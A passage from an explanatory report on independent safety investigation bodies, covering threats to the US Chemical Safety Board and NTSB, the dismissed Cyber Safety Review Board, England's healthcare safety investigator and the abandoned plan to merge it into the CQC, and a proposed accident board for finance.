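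Knowledge also spreads poorly from one company to another. Investigators of the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995. Air France, which also flew Concorde, had not made them. British Airways had no authority over its competitor, and a recommendation from an airline carries even less weight than one from a board.

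Practical knowledge needs people to hold it. Lance Marston, a track inspector at Norfolk Southern, told Murphy and colleagues that automated equipment detects some faults well, such as rails that are too far apart. But according to figures from both the industry and the unions, more than two-thirds of the problems that human inspectors look for, including broken rails, are ones the equipment is not designed to find. Christie Lee, a BNSF track inspector for two decades, said her territory once had three inspectors for about 70 miles and now has two for more than 90. In December 2025 the FRA allowed participating railroads to halve their weekly visual inspections if they met other safety and reporting conditions. The railroads argue that combining automated and human inspection will improve safety. But inspectors who visit a stretch of track less often will know less about how it normally looks,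 and the NTSB cannot supply that knowledge from its files.

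## How investigation bodies lose funding, members and independence

The government that created an investigation board can cut its budget, leave its seats empty, remove its members, merge it into another agency or close it. The board's published reports would probably survive, because companies, lawyers and libraries keep copies, but a weakened board leaves some accidents uninvestigated and some recommendations without follow-up. President Trump has repeatedly tried to close the CSB, has removed two members of the NTSB, and has dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions. The CSB and NTSB are still working.

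### Six requests to end the chemical board's funding

The Clean Air Act establishes the CSB, so a president cannot close it alone. Trump has instead asked Congress to stop funding it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. He did so throughout his first term and again in 2025 and 2026. Congress had refused five requests before the sixth, for fiscal 2027.

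In 2018, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee unanimously approved a spending bill that kept the board's budget at $11 million. According to Safety+Health's *Senate joins House in approving budget for CSB*, the committee wanted the board to keep investigating accidents independently and sharing the lessons with industry. The budget reached $14.4 million by fiscal 2023 and stayed there for three years, while inflation reduced its buying power.

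In 2025 the White House asked only for enough money to close the board. The House's bill offered $8.2 million and the Senate's $14.4 million, and in January 2026 Congress settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The final votes, 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, are weak evidence of support for the CSB because the same bill funded the EPA and four federal departments. The $14 million is better evidence because it was much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's.

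The fiscal 2027 budget debate began the same way, with Trump requesting no money for the board and a House subcommittee proposing about $8.2 million. On May 26, 2026, a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. CSB investigators reached the site the next day. Ten days after the disaster, the full House Appropriations Committee reported a bill with $14 million for the board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, credits the $14 million to her. She represents Longview and sits on the committee.

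The Longview mill disaster probably changed the committee's figure, but it may not have changed the final result. Congress had raised the same $8.2 million to $14 million only months before the disaster.

The board's money was due to run out on September 30, when the Longview investigation would be four months old. On September 2 Trump signed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until December 11, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Both chambers had agreed to keep spending generally at the previous year's level, which for the CSB is $14 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its final five spending bills on November 16, but Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat, warned that Congress had yet to settle total spending for the year, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft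 Would Spend More Than House*. By late November the sixth request had not stopped the board, but Congress had not given it a full year's budget.

### The case for closing it

The White House budget office gave Sherwood (2026) two reasons for eliminating the CSB, reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*. It called the CSB "an unconstitutional independent agency" that infringes the President's right to oversee the executive branch, and it considered the board redundant because the EPA and OSHA already have authority over chemical accidents. Saving money is a less convincing motive, since the CSB receives about 33 cents of every $1,000 in the spending bill that funds it.

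The claim of duplication is partly right, since all three agencies may investigate the same accident. But Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, says in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that the regulators look mainly for broken rules, while the CSB also looks for other causes. Senators gave the same answer when they proposed the board. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, for example, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance.

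The EPA or OSHA could hire people to do the same work, but those investigators would sometimes have to criticize their own employer. Early in 2026 the CSB publicly opposed the administration's plan to loosen the Risk Management Program, the EPA's rules for preventing chemical accidents, calling the plan "a significant step backwards". An investigation unit inside the EPA would have found it much harder to publish that opinion. The dispute may have given the White House another reason to want to close the board, although Trump first asked Congress to end its funding nine years earlier.

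Barab found the proposal ironic because the board advises companies without punishing them, the approach Trump's officials say they prefer. Companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of its more than 1,000 recommendations. This suggests they find some of the advice useful, but a company can follow a recommendation without wanting to pay for the board that made it. Worker advocates also defended the board. Maya Nye of Coming Clean, an environmental health organization, said that workers are usually "hurt first and worst".

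### The board's own weaknesses

Former members of the CSB defend the board but don't claim that it works well. Catherine Sandoval, a member until July 2025, said that companies report about eight chemical incidents a month and that the board can investigate only a small share of them. In June 2026 it had nine investigations open, including Longview. Most investigations take six to 18 months, so the board probably examines about one in ten reported incidents. It favors those with the most deaths or the widest relevance to industry.

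The board's own problems have also slowed its work. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that, according to some former members, political disputes over its work made it hard to keep consistent leadership and sometimes delayed investigations and recommendations. Beth Rosenberg, who served in 2013 and 2014, described the board as "already weak". Delays matter because other plants may have the same fault while they wait for the findings. But closing the board would not speed up the findings, and the disputes are mostly a reason to make better appointments.

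In mid-2026 only two of the CSB's five seats had members, both nominated by President Biden, and Trump had chosen not to fill the others. Members serve five-year terms, so if he appoints nobody, the board could eventually have no one to approve its reports, letting him halt much of its work without a vote in Congress. Several federal advisory boards on health and safety are already almost inactive because the administration did not appoint members or call meetings. Gluesenkamp Perez, an ally of the CSB, wants its vacancies to go to people who have worked in mills and similar plants.

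Congress has also attached conditions to the CSB's funding. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), a law firm's note to companies the board might investigate, explains that the CSB may have no more than three career senior executives and must share the EPA's inspector general. The inspector general can check how the board spends its money, which is reasonable for an agency with fewer than 50 employees, but the EPA is also one of the agencies the board is supposed to examine. The firm expected the $400,000 reduction in the 2026 budget to make little difference to its clients.

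A cut to $8.2 million would have made much more difference. A major accident can require about 20 investigators, a large part of the CSB's staff. Critics of the cut feared that the Longview report would arrive late, cover less or never appear. The public would still have heard about the disaster from reporters and the courts, but other mills with similar tanks would have had less chance of learning why the Longview tank failed.

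### Who would follow up the recommendations

If the CSB closed, someone else would have to judge the replies to its open recommendations. The CSB's one-page budget request for fiscal 2027 contains no plan for this work. Its reports could stay online for decades while companies quietly abandoned the changes they had promised.

The obvious successors to the board are the EPA and OSHA, since the administration argues that they already do its job. But Congress created the board partly to send recommendations to the EPA, which would then be judging its own responses. In most of the refusals that the NTSB reported for 2025, the recipient claimed that it had already solved the problem. A merger, such as the planned absorption of England's health investigator, can keep staff and files together, but it may put them under an agency whose work they used to examine.

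### Removals at the NTSB

The NTSB has not had to fight for its existence. Congress raised its funding from $129.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $145 million in fiscal 2025, and Trump asked for at least as much for 2027. Its staff still fell to 416 during the federal hiring freeze, although it obtained some exemptions for investigators. It also needs another $42 million to move its headquarters, and it warned Congress that it would have to cut safety staff significantly without this money.

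The NTSB's members have been less secure than its funding. In May 2025 Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat appointed by Biden. Experts could not remember a similar dismissal at the NTSB, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). Brown challenged his removal in court, and the legal group Democracy Forward filed a discrimination claim for him. The White House said Trump had acted lawfully and had removed Brown because of his performance.

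In March 2026 the White House removed NTSB member Todd Inman, whose term ran until the end of 2027. He had represented the board publicly after the collision near Reagan National Airport and the UPS crash in Louisville. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) lists accusations including drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied them and called his dismissal "a political hit job". He is a Republican who had worked in Trump's first administration, so this does not look like a simple case of the President removing an opponent. If the accusations are true, the White House had good grounds to dismiss him. But it announced them only after he had made his removal public, and no independent body had ruled on them.

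According to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*, the Senate had just confirmed John DeLeeuw, formerly the top safety executive at American Airlines. He took Brown's seat, which left the board with two members from each party. By law the President's party may hold three of the five seats, so Trump could appoint another Republican. In August, Ryan's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (2026) reported that Michael Graham's departure would reduce the board to three members unless someone new joined before October 2.

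The NTSB's investigators keep working when board seats are vacant. They held the public hearing on the Louisville crash in May 2026, two months after Inman left, and office heads can approve many reports on the board's behalf. Members must still handle major reports and assess replies to recommendations. With fewer members, the board has less time for this work and each member has more influence over the result.

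Fear of dismissal could also make members reluctant to blame the government, but the board's findings so far give no sign of this. A month after Brown's removal, it named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a factor in the Alaska Airlines accident. In January 2026 it included the FAA's failures in the probable cause of the Washington collision. The evidence in both cases was strong and the public was watching closely, so these were easy tests of the board's independence. Fearful members might be more likely to soften a finding in a minor case, or to close a recommendation that an agency disliked, and outsiders would seldom notice.

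### Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it much easier for a president to dismiss the members of independent agencies. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed a president to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three that the limit was unconstitutional and that he could fire them.

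The ruling overturned most of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts left one exception, under which Congress may still protect the members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

An investigation board has a better claim to this exception than the FTC does, because it cannot make rules or punish anyone. But the NTSB also decides appeals from pilots and mariners whose certificates the government has suspended or refused, and it can force witnesses to testify. A court might treat either power as executive. The CSB can issue subpoenas but does not hear such appeals, so its claim may be slightly stronger. If neither board qualifies, a fixed term will not protect members from being removed before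 it ends. Brown's lawsuit has probably become harder to win.

The ruling also weakens the constitutional argument for closing the CSB that the White House budget office had made four weeks earlier. If the board exercises executive power, the President can now remove its members and already has the control the budget office wanted. If it exercises none, Congress can constitutionally keep it independent. Either way, the Constitution does not require Congress to stop funding it. The administration could still object to other protections, such as the ban on officials reviewing the board's reports before publication, but the ruling concerned only the power to dismiss.

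### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had less protection than either of the others. The Biden administration created it as the NTSB's counterpart for cyberspace, to investigate major security incidents. Congress had not established it by statute, so the next administration could end its work without Congress's permission.

After returning to office in 2025, Trump dismissed the board, which was about three years old and was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and broadband networks. The intruders may have been able to spy on the communications of more than a million people, including presidential candidates. This account comes from *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to Trump. It draws on *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body* by Murray, a professor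 of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne who considered the dismissal risky. Puri also blames the dismissal for cyberattacks in November 2026, but their timing does not show that a review board would have prevented them.

The more certain loss is the explanation of Salt Typhoon that the board was preparing. Dismissing investigators during an inquiry harms the record more than dismissing them afterward, because they may not yet have written down what they know. The phone companies still have their own evidence, but they have customers and lawsuits to think about, and each saw only the attack on its own network. A board could have compared their accounts, as the NTSB did with the engine mount failures that Boeing and the FAA knew about separately.

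### What protected the chemical board

The clearest difference between the CSB and the cyber board is that Congress created the CSB by statute. The CSB could not close without a decision by Congress, which gave its supporters time to object each year. Bills for a new cyber and AI board would give that board the same protection. But a statute does not guarantee money or members. Congress created the CSB in 1990 and did not fund it until 1998, and three of its seats are still empty.

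The CSB also has supporters in Congress whose voters live near chemical plants. Gluesenkamp Perez defended it within days of the Longview disaster. A spokesperson for Senator Shelley Moore Capito said she had long supported the board, which has opened eight investigations in her state of West Virginia since 2008, but did not say whether she would oppose the latest cut. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, represents Washington State and had fought the previous year's proposal to end the funding. People whose phone records have been stolen are spread across the country and may not know about the theft, so no member of Congress has the same reason to defend a cyber board.

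Local support for the CSB is strongest just after a disaster and in places that have had one, but the board's recommendations are most useful to plants that have not yet had an accident. The annual budget makes this worse, because the CSB has to justify its funding to Congress every year, including years when there has been no recent accident to show why the board is needed.

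## Creating an investigation body for English health care

According to *A new national safety investigator for healthcare* (Macrae and Vincent, 2017), the English National Health Service (NHS) became the first health system in the world with a specialist agency to investigate safety failures across the whole service in April 2017. Its founders borrowed the idea from the boards that investigate transport accidents. The agency worked for more than six years without a law of its own. Less than three years after it got one, ministers introduced a bill to abolish the agency, but they dropped the plan in October 2026.

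### The case for an outside investigator

The official report *An Organisation with a Memory* led to a national system for collecting reports of incidents in the NHS. *Learning from failure* (Macrae and Vincent, 2014) proposed going further, with an independent investigator similar to the British branches that examine air, rail and marine accidents. Incident reports usually deal with what went wrong in one place. Public inquiries have a wider scope but are slow and expensive, and the one into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust cost £13.6 million.

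The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee took up the proposal. Its witnesses included Keith Conradi, then the chief inspector of air accidents (*Oral evidence*, 2015). The committee published its report that March, and UK Parliament's *New independent investigator of clinical accidents needed, say Committee* (2015) summarizes it. The health secretary estimated that 12,000 people a year died avoidably in hospital, while NHS England, which oversees the service, received more than 10,000 reports of serious incidents. Such incidents need not be fatal. In 2013, for example, staff at Doncaster Royal Infirmary accidentally injected disinfectant into a patient during a routine angiography, and surgeons had to amputate her leg. Since the two totals are close and the reports include nonfatal incidents, many avoidable deaths probably never led to a serious incident report.

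Hospitals mostly investigated themselves. The committee found the process complicated, far too slow and "preoccupied with blame or avoiding financial liability". Scores of organizations had some role in complaints or safety, but none investigated the worst failures systematically and independently.

Lessons also did not spread between hospitals. *NHS 'Learning from Deaths' reports*, a later study of what hospital trusts said they had learned from patients' deaths, found that earlier national and international reports had already identified most of the lessons. Trusts were still finding that staff had monitored patients poorly or had not noticed them getting worse.

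### Six years without a law

The government accepted the committee's recommendation, and an Expert Advisory Group then advised on the design of the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB). The group's first recommendation was that Parliament should establish HSIB in law, so that it would be independent and seen to be independent. In June 2016 MPs warned that HSIB would fail without such a law (Wired-Gov, *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch will fail without legislation, say MPs*).

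The government opened HSIB in 2017 anyway, inside an existing NHS body, and NHS England later became its host. A parliamentary committee examined a draft bill in 2018, and Parliament passed the Health and Care Act in 2022. In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB. Its investigators can enter premises, demand documents, and examine private health care as well as the NHS.

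The committee had listed five features that the new body needed. Some took years to arrive, and HSSIB still lacks others.

| What the committee wanted in 2015 | HSIB, 2017–2023 | HSSIB, since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accountability to Parliament | Belonged to the NHS's national management | A separate public body, but the health department sponsors it |
| A safe space where patients and staff can talk freely | A principle that investigators followed, without a statute behind it | A statute keeps evidence out of legal and regulatory proceedings |
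| Independence from hospitals, funders and regulators | Chose its own cases, but its host oversaw the hospitals | Independent of NHS England and the care regulator |
| Power to publish, while other bodies make sure recipients act | Published reports, but nobody had clear responsibility for checking what recipients did | Publishes reports, and politicians still disagree about who should follow them up |
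| Substantial investigative capacity | National and maternity programs | National investigations and training for NHS staff, without the maternity program |

### Choosing about 30 cases a year

HSIB planned about 30 national investigations a year, or roughly one for every 330 of the 10,000 serious incidents. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, and even the CSB probably looks at about one in ten of the chemical incidents that companies report. Local staff still had to investigate nearly everything that went wrong in English hospitals, and HSIB's value depended on choosing cases with lessons that applied elsewhere.

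Crompton, Waring and colleagues (2024), in *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?*, examined how well this worked. They interviewed 33 people between 2019 and early 2021, 19 from HSIB and 14 from other organizations. The study is not independent of HSIB, whose leaders helped to design it and whose chief executive co-wrote it. Another co-author, Macrae, had originally proposed such a body. Because of these ties, the study's criticisms of HSIB are more credible than its praise.

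At first, HSIB investigations started from a "reference event", a single incident meant to illustrate a wider danger. Investigators told Crompton and colleagues that it was not always clear why managers had picked one event over another, or whether the chosen event represented a common problem. One wanted a better reason for choosing an event than that it had seemed "particularly interesting or serious". Some thought a close study of one event might repeat what the hospital had already done. Others said there was no agreed method for identifying a danger across the NHS from one patient's case, so investigators relied partly on "hunches".

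In response, HSIB gave its data analysts a larger role in choosing cases and set up a panel of clinical and safety specialists to define the purpose of each investigation. It later moved away from single reference events and began combining several sources of information about the most serious dangers.

HSIB ran a separate program for maternity care, in which it investigated every safety incident that maternity services reported to it, replacing the hospitals' own inquiries. This is closer to how the NTSB treats aircraft accidents, and nobody has to guess which cases matter. But it requires many investigations into one kind of care, each producing findings about a single family's case. According to HSIB's *Maternity investigations programme to be hosted by Care Quality Commission*, the program moved in October 2023 to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care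 in England. The regulator therefore already housed the investigations of individual maternity cases when ministers proposed moving the national investigations there too.

### Investigators from hospitals and from transport

HSIB hired people who had investigated incidents in the NHS and people from other fields, including transport and the military. Crompton and colleagues report that the mixture was useful because outsiders noticed inconsistencies that health workers took for granted. It also caused antagonism. The health workers understood hospitals, while the outsiders knew more about investigation methods but often disregarded how complicated health care is.

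The two groups had no common method. Investigators combined techniques from their previous jobs, and one member of staff had found no evidence that any tool worked better than another. Most of the tools came from transport, and few had been tried in a hospital. Some investigators opposed a standard method because critics could then claim that a different method would have led to a different conclusion. For a time, managers also gave each new case to the next investigator in line, which staff compared to a taxi rank. An investigator with the right expertise could therefore miss a case, and HSIB soon began matching people to cases.

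A King's Fund review of HSIB's culture and leadership in 2022 found more serious problems, including a lack of unity between professional groups that complicated investigations. Crompton and colleagues credit the review with prompting many of HSIB's later changes in management and quality assurance. Their own interviews suggest that mistrust went fairly deep. Two HSIB employees refused to be recorded for fear of being identified, at a time when HSIB was asking hospital staff across England to speak to it in confidence.

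### Safe space and the patient's right to know

HSSIB calls its legal protection for evidence "protected disclosure". According to HSSIB, investigators must not share the evidence they collect with anyone outside the organization, and no court or regulator may use it in proceedings. This is stricter than the American system for air accidents, in which the NTSB publishes much of its evidence.

HSIB's investigators thought people spoke differently to them because HSIB had no power to punish. One told Crompton and colleagues that staff relaxed when they heard that the interviewer was not a regulator. *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning* (Macrae, 2018) defended the safe-space principle while a parliamentary committee examined the draft bill. It also cited a news report of concern that safe spaces would increase litigation. This could happen if families who cannot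 see the investigators' evidence go to court to find out what happened.

Patients have a much stronger claim to the facts than airline passengers do. The NHS has a legal duty of candor, which requires it to be open with patients and families after something goes wrong that causes or could cause significant harm. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a legal critique of the safe space, treats the public interest as the best argument for the safe space, since safer care would benefit everyone who uses the health service. But it points out that nobody has shown that protected interviews make care safer. An independent member of HSIB's advisory panel conceded that the idea was untested.

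The duties of candor and confidentiality can coexist in principle, because candor binds the hospital and confidentiality binds the investigator. A family should be able to learn the facts from the hospital even if HSSIB keeps a nurse's statement confidential. In practice, hospitals often break the duty of candor. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026) describes a trust that classed an incident in which someone could have died as "low harm", so that it did not have to report it to the CQC. The trust reported itself only after the Ombudsman intervened. A family in that position might reasonably object to a second organization that knows more than it can tell them.

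The emphasis on avoiding blame has also drawn criticism. In 2026 the Thirlwall Inquiry reported on hospital leaders who had been slow to act when doctors repeatedly raised concerns about patients' safety. According to Mondaq's *Has The NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, the inquiry warned that parts of the NHS may have become so intent on finding faults in the system that they were reluctant to hold individuals responsible, though it did not call for a return to punishment. This objection applies more to how hospitals manage their staff than to HSSIB, which was never meant to decide who should be disciplined. Others still have to make those decisions, without using HSSIB's interviews.

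### An investigation of mental health crises

HSSIB now investigates problems that go well beyond a single accident, such as the care of people who go to hospital emergency departments in a mental health crisis. About 504,000 visits a year, or 3 percent of the total, are related to mental health, and these patients are three times as likely as others to remain for more than 12 hours. According to *Mental Health Crisis Care* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, HSSIB published an interim report in April 2026 and a second report in September. A related investigation of how the 999 emergency line and the 111 advice line respond to such calls is due to report in April 2027, and HSSIB may then bring the themes together in a final report.

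The investigators heard of one young person who had waited in an emergency department for six weeks. They found that when a patient met the criteria for detention under the Mental Health Act, teams disagreed about who should make decisions and provide care. Some hospitals could call on more psychiatric help than others, and too few specialists were available to carry out the legal assessments. Organizations also had trouble sharing information.

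HSSIB made two recommendations, both to the health department and NHS England. The first was to set minimum national standards for running and designing emergency departments. The second, which begins "Ensure people in mental health crisis in EDs are kept safe", was for a program of work on responsibilities, escalation of delays, staffing and measurement. HSSIB also made two safety observations, which are suggestions for bodies it did not formally ask to act. In one, it proposed that regulators review how they monitor this kind of care.

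These requests are much broader than the NTSB's to De Havilland Canada, which fixed its problem by changing a maintenance manual. An outsider can check whether a manual calls for a new lock ring, but it would be hard to tell when a request to keep people in crisis safe had been met. American freight railroads seemed to learn more from specific requests than from explanations, which suggests that the second recommendation is the weaker of the two. Narrower requests may not be possible, because the problem was not caused by the failure of a single part.

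It is too early to judge the replies to a report published in September. NHS England may not last long enough to finish the work, because the government's Health Bill would abolish it and give most of its functions to the health department, which would then take over both recommendations.

### Whether anyone acted on the findings

The public can search HSSIB's *Patient safety investigations* by theme and by recipient of its recommendations. Recipients include the General Medical Council, the prison service and the British Standards Institution, so the investigators have used their power to look beyond hospitals. The status menu lists investigations only as "launched" or "published", whereas the NTSB's CAROL database tracks what recipients did in response.

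Several of the people Crompton and colleagues interviewed outside HSIB thought its recommendations lacked force. One said they needed a connection to "the engine that drives improvements", which was poorly defined. Another wanted somebody to ask hospitals why they had not learned from the previous investigation. The study did not track what changed after any investigation, so it can't show whether these critics were right about the results.

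National statistics do not settle the matter either. The Commons committee counted 338 "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, in 2013–14. Morgan's opinion article *Andy Burnham risks another Mid Staffs scandal* gives 403 for the year to March 2026, a rise of 19 percent. Morgan is a Liberal Democrat MP who opposed the government's plans for HSSIB. The increase might reflect more operations, better reporting or changes in what counts as a never event. A body that investigates a few dozen subjects a year would also be unlikely to change the total quickly.

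### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

In 2024 the health secretary asked Penny Dash, who had just reviewed the CQC, to review the organizations responsible for patient safety. She reported in July 2025 that their work overlapped and that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. She proposed that the CQC take over HSSIB's functions. The government agreed and put the transfer in its Health Bill in May 2026.

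The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet, argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator. The CQC's inspectors would learn from the investigators, and a National Quality Board would prioritise recommendations and check what happened to them. The ban on sharing protected evidence would still apply, even within the CQC, unless the law allowed an exception. The department also promised not to make the transfer until the CQC, which was trying to recover its effectiveness, had improved.

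The government was addressing a real weakness. Outsiders had told Crompton and colleagues that only organizations with "teeth" could get their recommendations followed, and the CQC can prosecute. But the same study found that staff spoke more freely to HSIB because it was not the regulator. Moving the investigators into the CQC might have given them more influence over hospitals but made staff less open with them.

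The same bill would also give the CQC up to five years, instead of three, to prosecute providers of unsafe care. Interviewees would have to trust an agency with more time to prosecute never to look at what its own investigators knew. In May, witnesses warned a Commons committee of a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers (Pye, 2026, *Moving NHS safety body into CQC could have ‘chilling effect’ for whistleblowers*). According to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*, the CQC also feared having to argue against itself in the High Court, presumably because its prosecutors might seek evidence that its investigators had to protect.

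MPs of several parties objected. Bernard Jenkin, who had chaired the 2015 committee, called the plan a "dreadful mistake", according to the patient safety campaigner James Titcombe. In March, Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported that an all-party group of MPs had asked the health secretary, Wes Streeting, to stop the merger. The group's co-chair, the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt, agreed that the safety system had become too complicated. He wanted someone to track HSSIB's recommendations and make sure recipients acted on them, a job the 2015 committee had expected outside bodies, including the CQC, to do. HSSIB did not campaign against the transfer but asked to remain a separate unit within the CQC, perhaps because the department that sponsored it had proposed the change.

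The Commons passed the bill in September with the transfer still in it, and the House of Lords first debated it on October 13. About a week later the government gave up the transfer, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On October 22 the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to include "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". The government has no majority in the Lords, and Yvette Cooper had replaced Streeting as health secretary. Either may explain the timing. Within another week Cooper also dropped the bill's plan to abolish Healthwatch, which represents patients.

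The bill was still before the Lords in mid-November, as Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026) reports, so the 2022 Act still protects HSSIB. As with the CSB, the government needed the legislature's approval to abolish it, and this gave its supporters several months to object. The government could probably have reorganized the old HSIB without a vote, because it was only a branch of the NHS.

### What did not carry over from aviation

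The principles of independence and not assigning blame moved from aviation to health care fairly easily, at least once Parliament had written them into law, but the methods were harder to transfer. Crompton and colleagues suggest that HSIB's founders might have learned more from earlier health inquiries and regulators, which had faced many of the same problems, than from transport.

Health investigators have less recorded evidence than air accident investigators, since a hospital ward has no equivalent of a flight recorder. When HSIB's investigators visited one hospital, according to a person there, they met staff and asked for guidelines and policies, which the hospital sent by email. The NTSB had much more evidence to draw on when its interviews about the Alaska Airlines door plug fell short. Health investigators may have patients' notes, but those usually record what staff did, not why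 they did it or what they failed to notice. Health investigators therefore depend more on interviews, and would lose more if people became afraid to talk.

The other difference is who runs the service. Soon after Macrae and Vincent published their proposal, Buttolph (2015), in *Independent safety investigation*, pointed out that the transport secretary does not run the airlines, railways or shipping that the transport branches investigate. The health secretary does run the NHS, and so can apply an accepted recommendation to hospitals throughout England, whereas the NTSB has to persuade the FAA to make a rule for private companies. But the health secretary's department also sponsors HSSIB, receives many of its recommendations and drafted the clause to abolish it. Hospital staff have fewer places to go if they fall out with their employer than a mechanic who can leave one airline for another,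 which gives them a further reason to be careful about what they tell an investigator.

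## The proposed accident board for finance

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT who also worked with the investment firm AlphaSimplex, proposed an accident board for finance in testimony submitted for a House committee hearing on November 13, 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. His Capital Markets Safety Board, modeled on the transport boards, would examine every failed financial institution, publish a report on each and recommend ways to avoid similar failures. England opened HSIB, a similar investigator for hospitals, more than eight years later, but Congress never created one for banks. It instead chose a temporary commission and a research office, and left reviews of costly bank failures to the inspectors general of the agencies that had supervised the banks.

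### The Capital Markets Safety Board

Lo's *Regulatory reform in the wake of the financial crisis of 2007-2008*, a revised version of the testimony, describes permanent teams of forensic accountants, lawyers and financial engineers. Lo thought that people who investigated one failure after another together would notice what the failures had in common. As an example of the usual method, he cited the government's April 1999 report on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had nearly collapsed the year before. Several agencies produced the report together with none in charge, and their staff had not regularly done such investigations as a team.

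Lo also wanted the public to be able to read how each firm had failed. After a USAir jet crashed on takeoff in 1992 with ice on its wings, killing 27 people, the NTSB found that the crew had taken off 35 minutes after de-icing without making sure the wings were clear. It also blamed the airline industry and the FAA for not giving crews suitable procedures for such delays. Lo credits the report with leading to de-icing practices that have saved many lives. Reports on failed banks and funds would work somewhat differently. Lo expected investors to use them to protect their money, which would push financial firms to become safer even if no regulator acted.

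A separate board could also examine the regulators. A bank supervisor that investigates a bank's failure must judge whether its own examiners missed the danger. The Department of Transportation was in a similar position when it housed the NTSB. Fuller's *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* describes the board's reports as helping to "guard the guardians" of air transport. *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2010) proposed the NTSB as a model for finance and other industries, emphasizing its lack of regulatory authority, its small staff and its use of outside experts and interested parties.

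Lo's board would also have had a job that the NTSB does not. It would have collected information from hedge funds and other lightly regulated firms, combined it with the regulators' data and mapped the connections between firms. Finance has no flight recorder, and Multinational Monitor quotes the risk expert Richard Bookstaber as saying that nobody can learn from past market crises "because we cannot recreate what occurred". But a board that watched for dangers would sometimes miss one and then have to investigate its own mistake. Combining monitoring with investigation would weaken the board's independence, which was one of the main reasons for having it.

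Lo conceded that the board would be expensive, since the specialists it needed could earn much more on Wall Street. He argued that if regulators had fully understood what Lehman's failure would do, the savings would have paid for the board for half a century. This assumes that regulators would have acted on the warning. According to CARF (2021), a finance research center at the University of Tokyo, many participants in a discussion of Lo's paper questioned whether such a board would be feasible or effective.

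### A commission and a data office

In 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a one-off body like the commission on the Challenger disaster, to explain the crisis. Its majority, all Democratic appointees, concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate management. Three Republican appointees gave more weight to a worldwide credit bubble, and a fourth blamed the government's housing policy. The commission then closed, so it could not test these three explanations against later failures. A permanent board might have disagreed just as much. *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises* (Bennear, 2014) treated the choice between one-off commissions and standing agencies as a question for research.

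The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) inside the Treasury. The OFR collects data and studies risks for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators. This is close to the monitoring Lo had in mind, but the OFR does not investigate individual failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes.

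The Office of Financial Research can still collect data that an investigator would otherwise lack. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back, usually soon afterward. Regulators had no data on repos that two firms arranged directly with each other, without a clearing house, until the office began collecting it. According to the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, this added more than $5 trillion of repos to the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. If a fund failed because lenders in these repos withdrew, investigators would have evidence that regulators lacked in 2008.

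The office's staff fell from 196 at the start of President Trump's second term to about 100 by March 2026, when managers announced layoffs that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Congressional Republicans had tried to eliminate the office in a 2025 bill, arguing that the council could do its own research, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill. Large financial firms pay for the office through fees, so shrinking it does not reduce the federal deficit.

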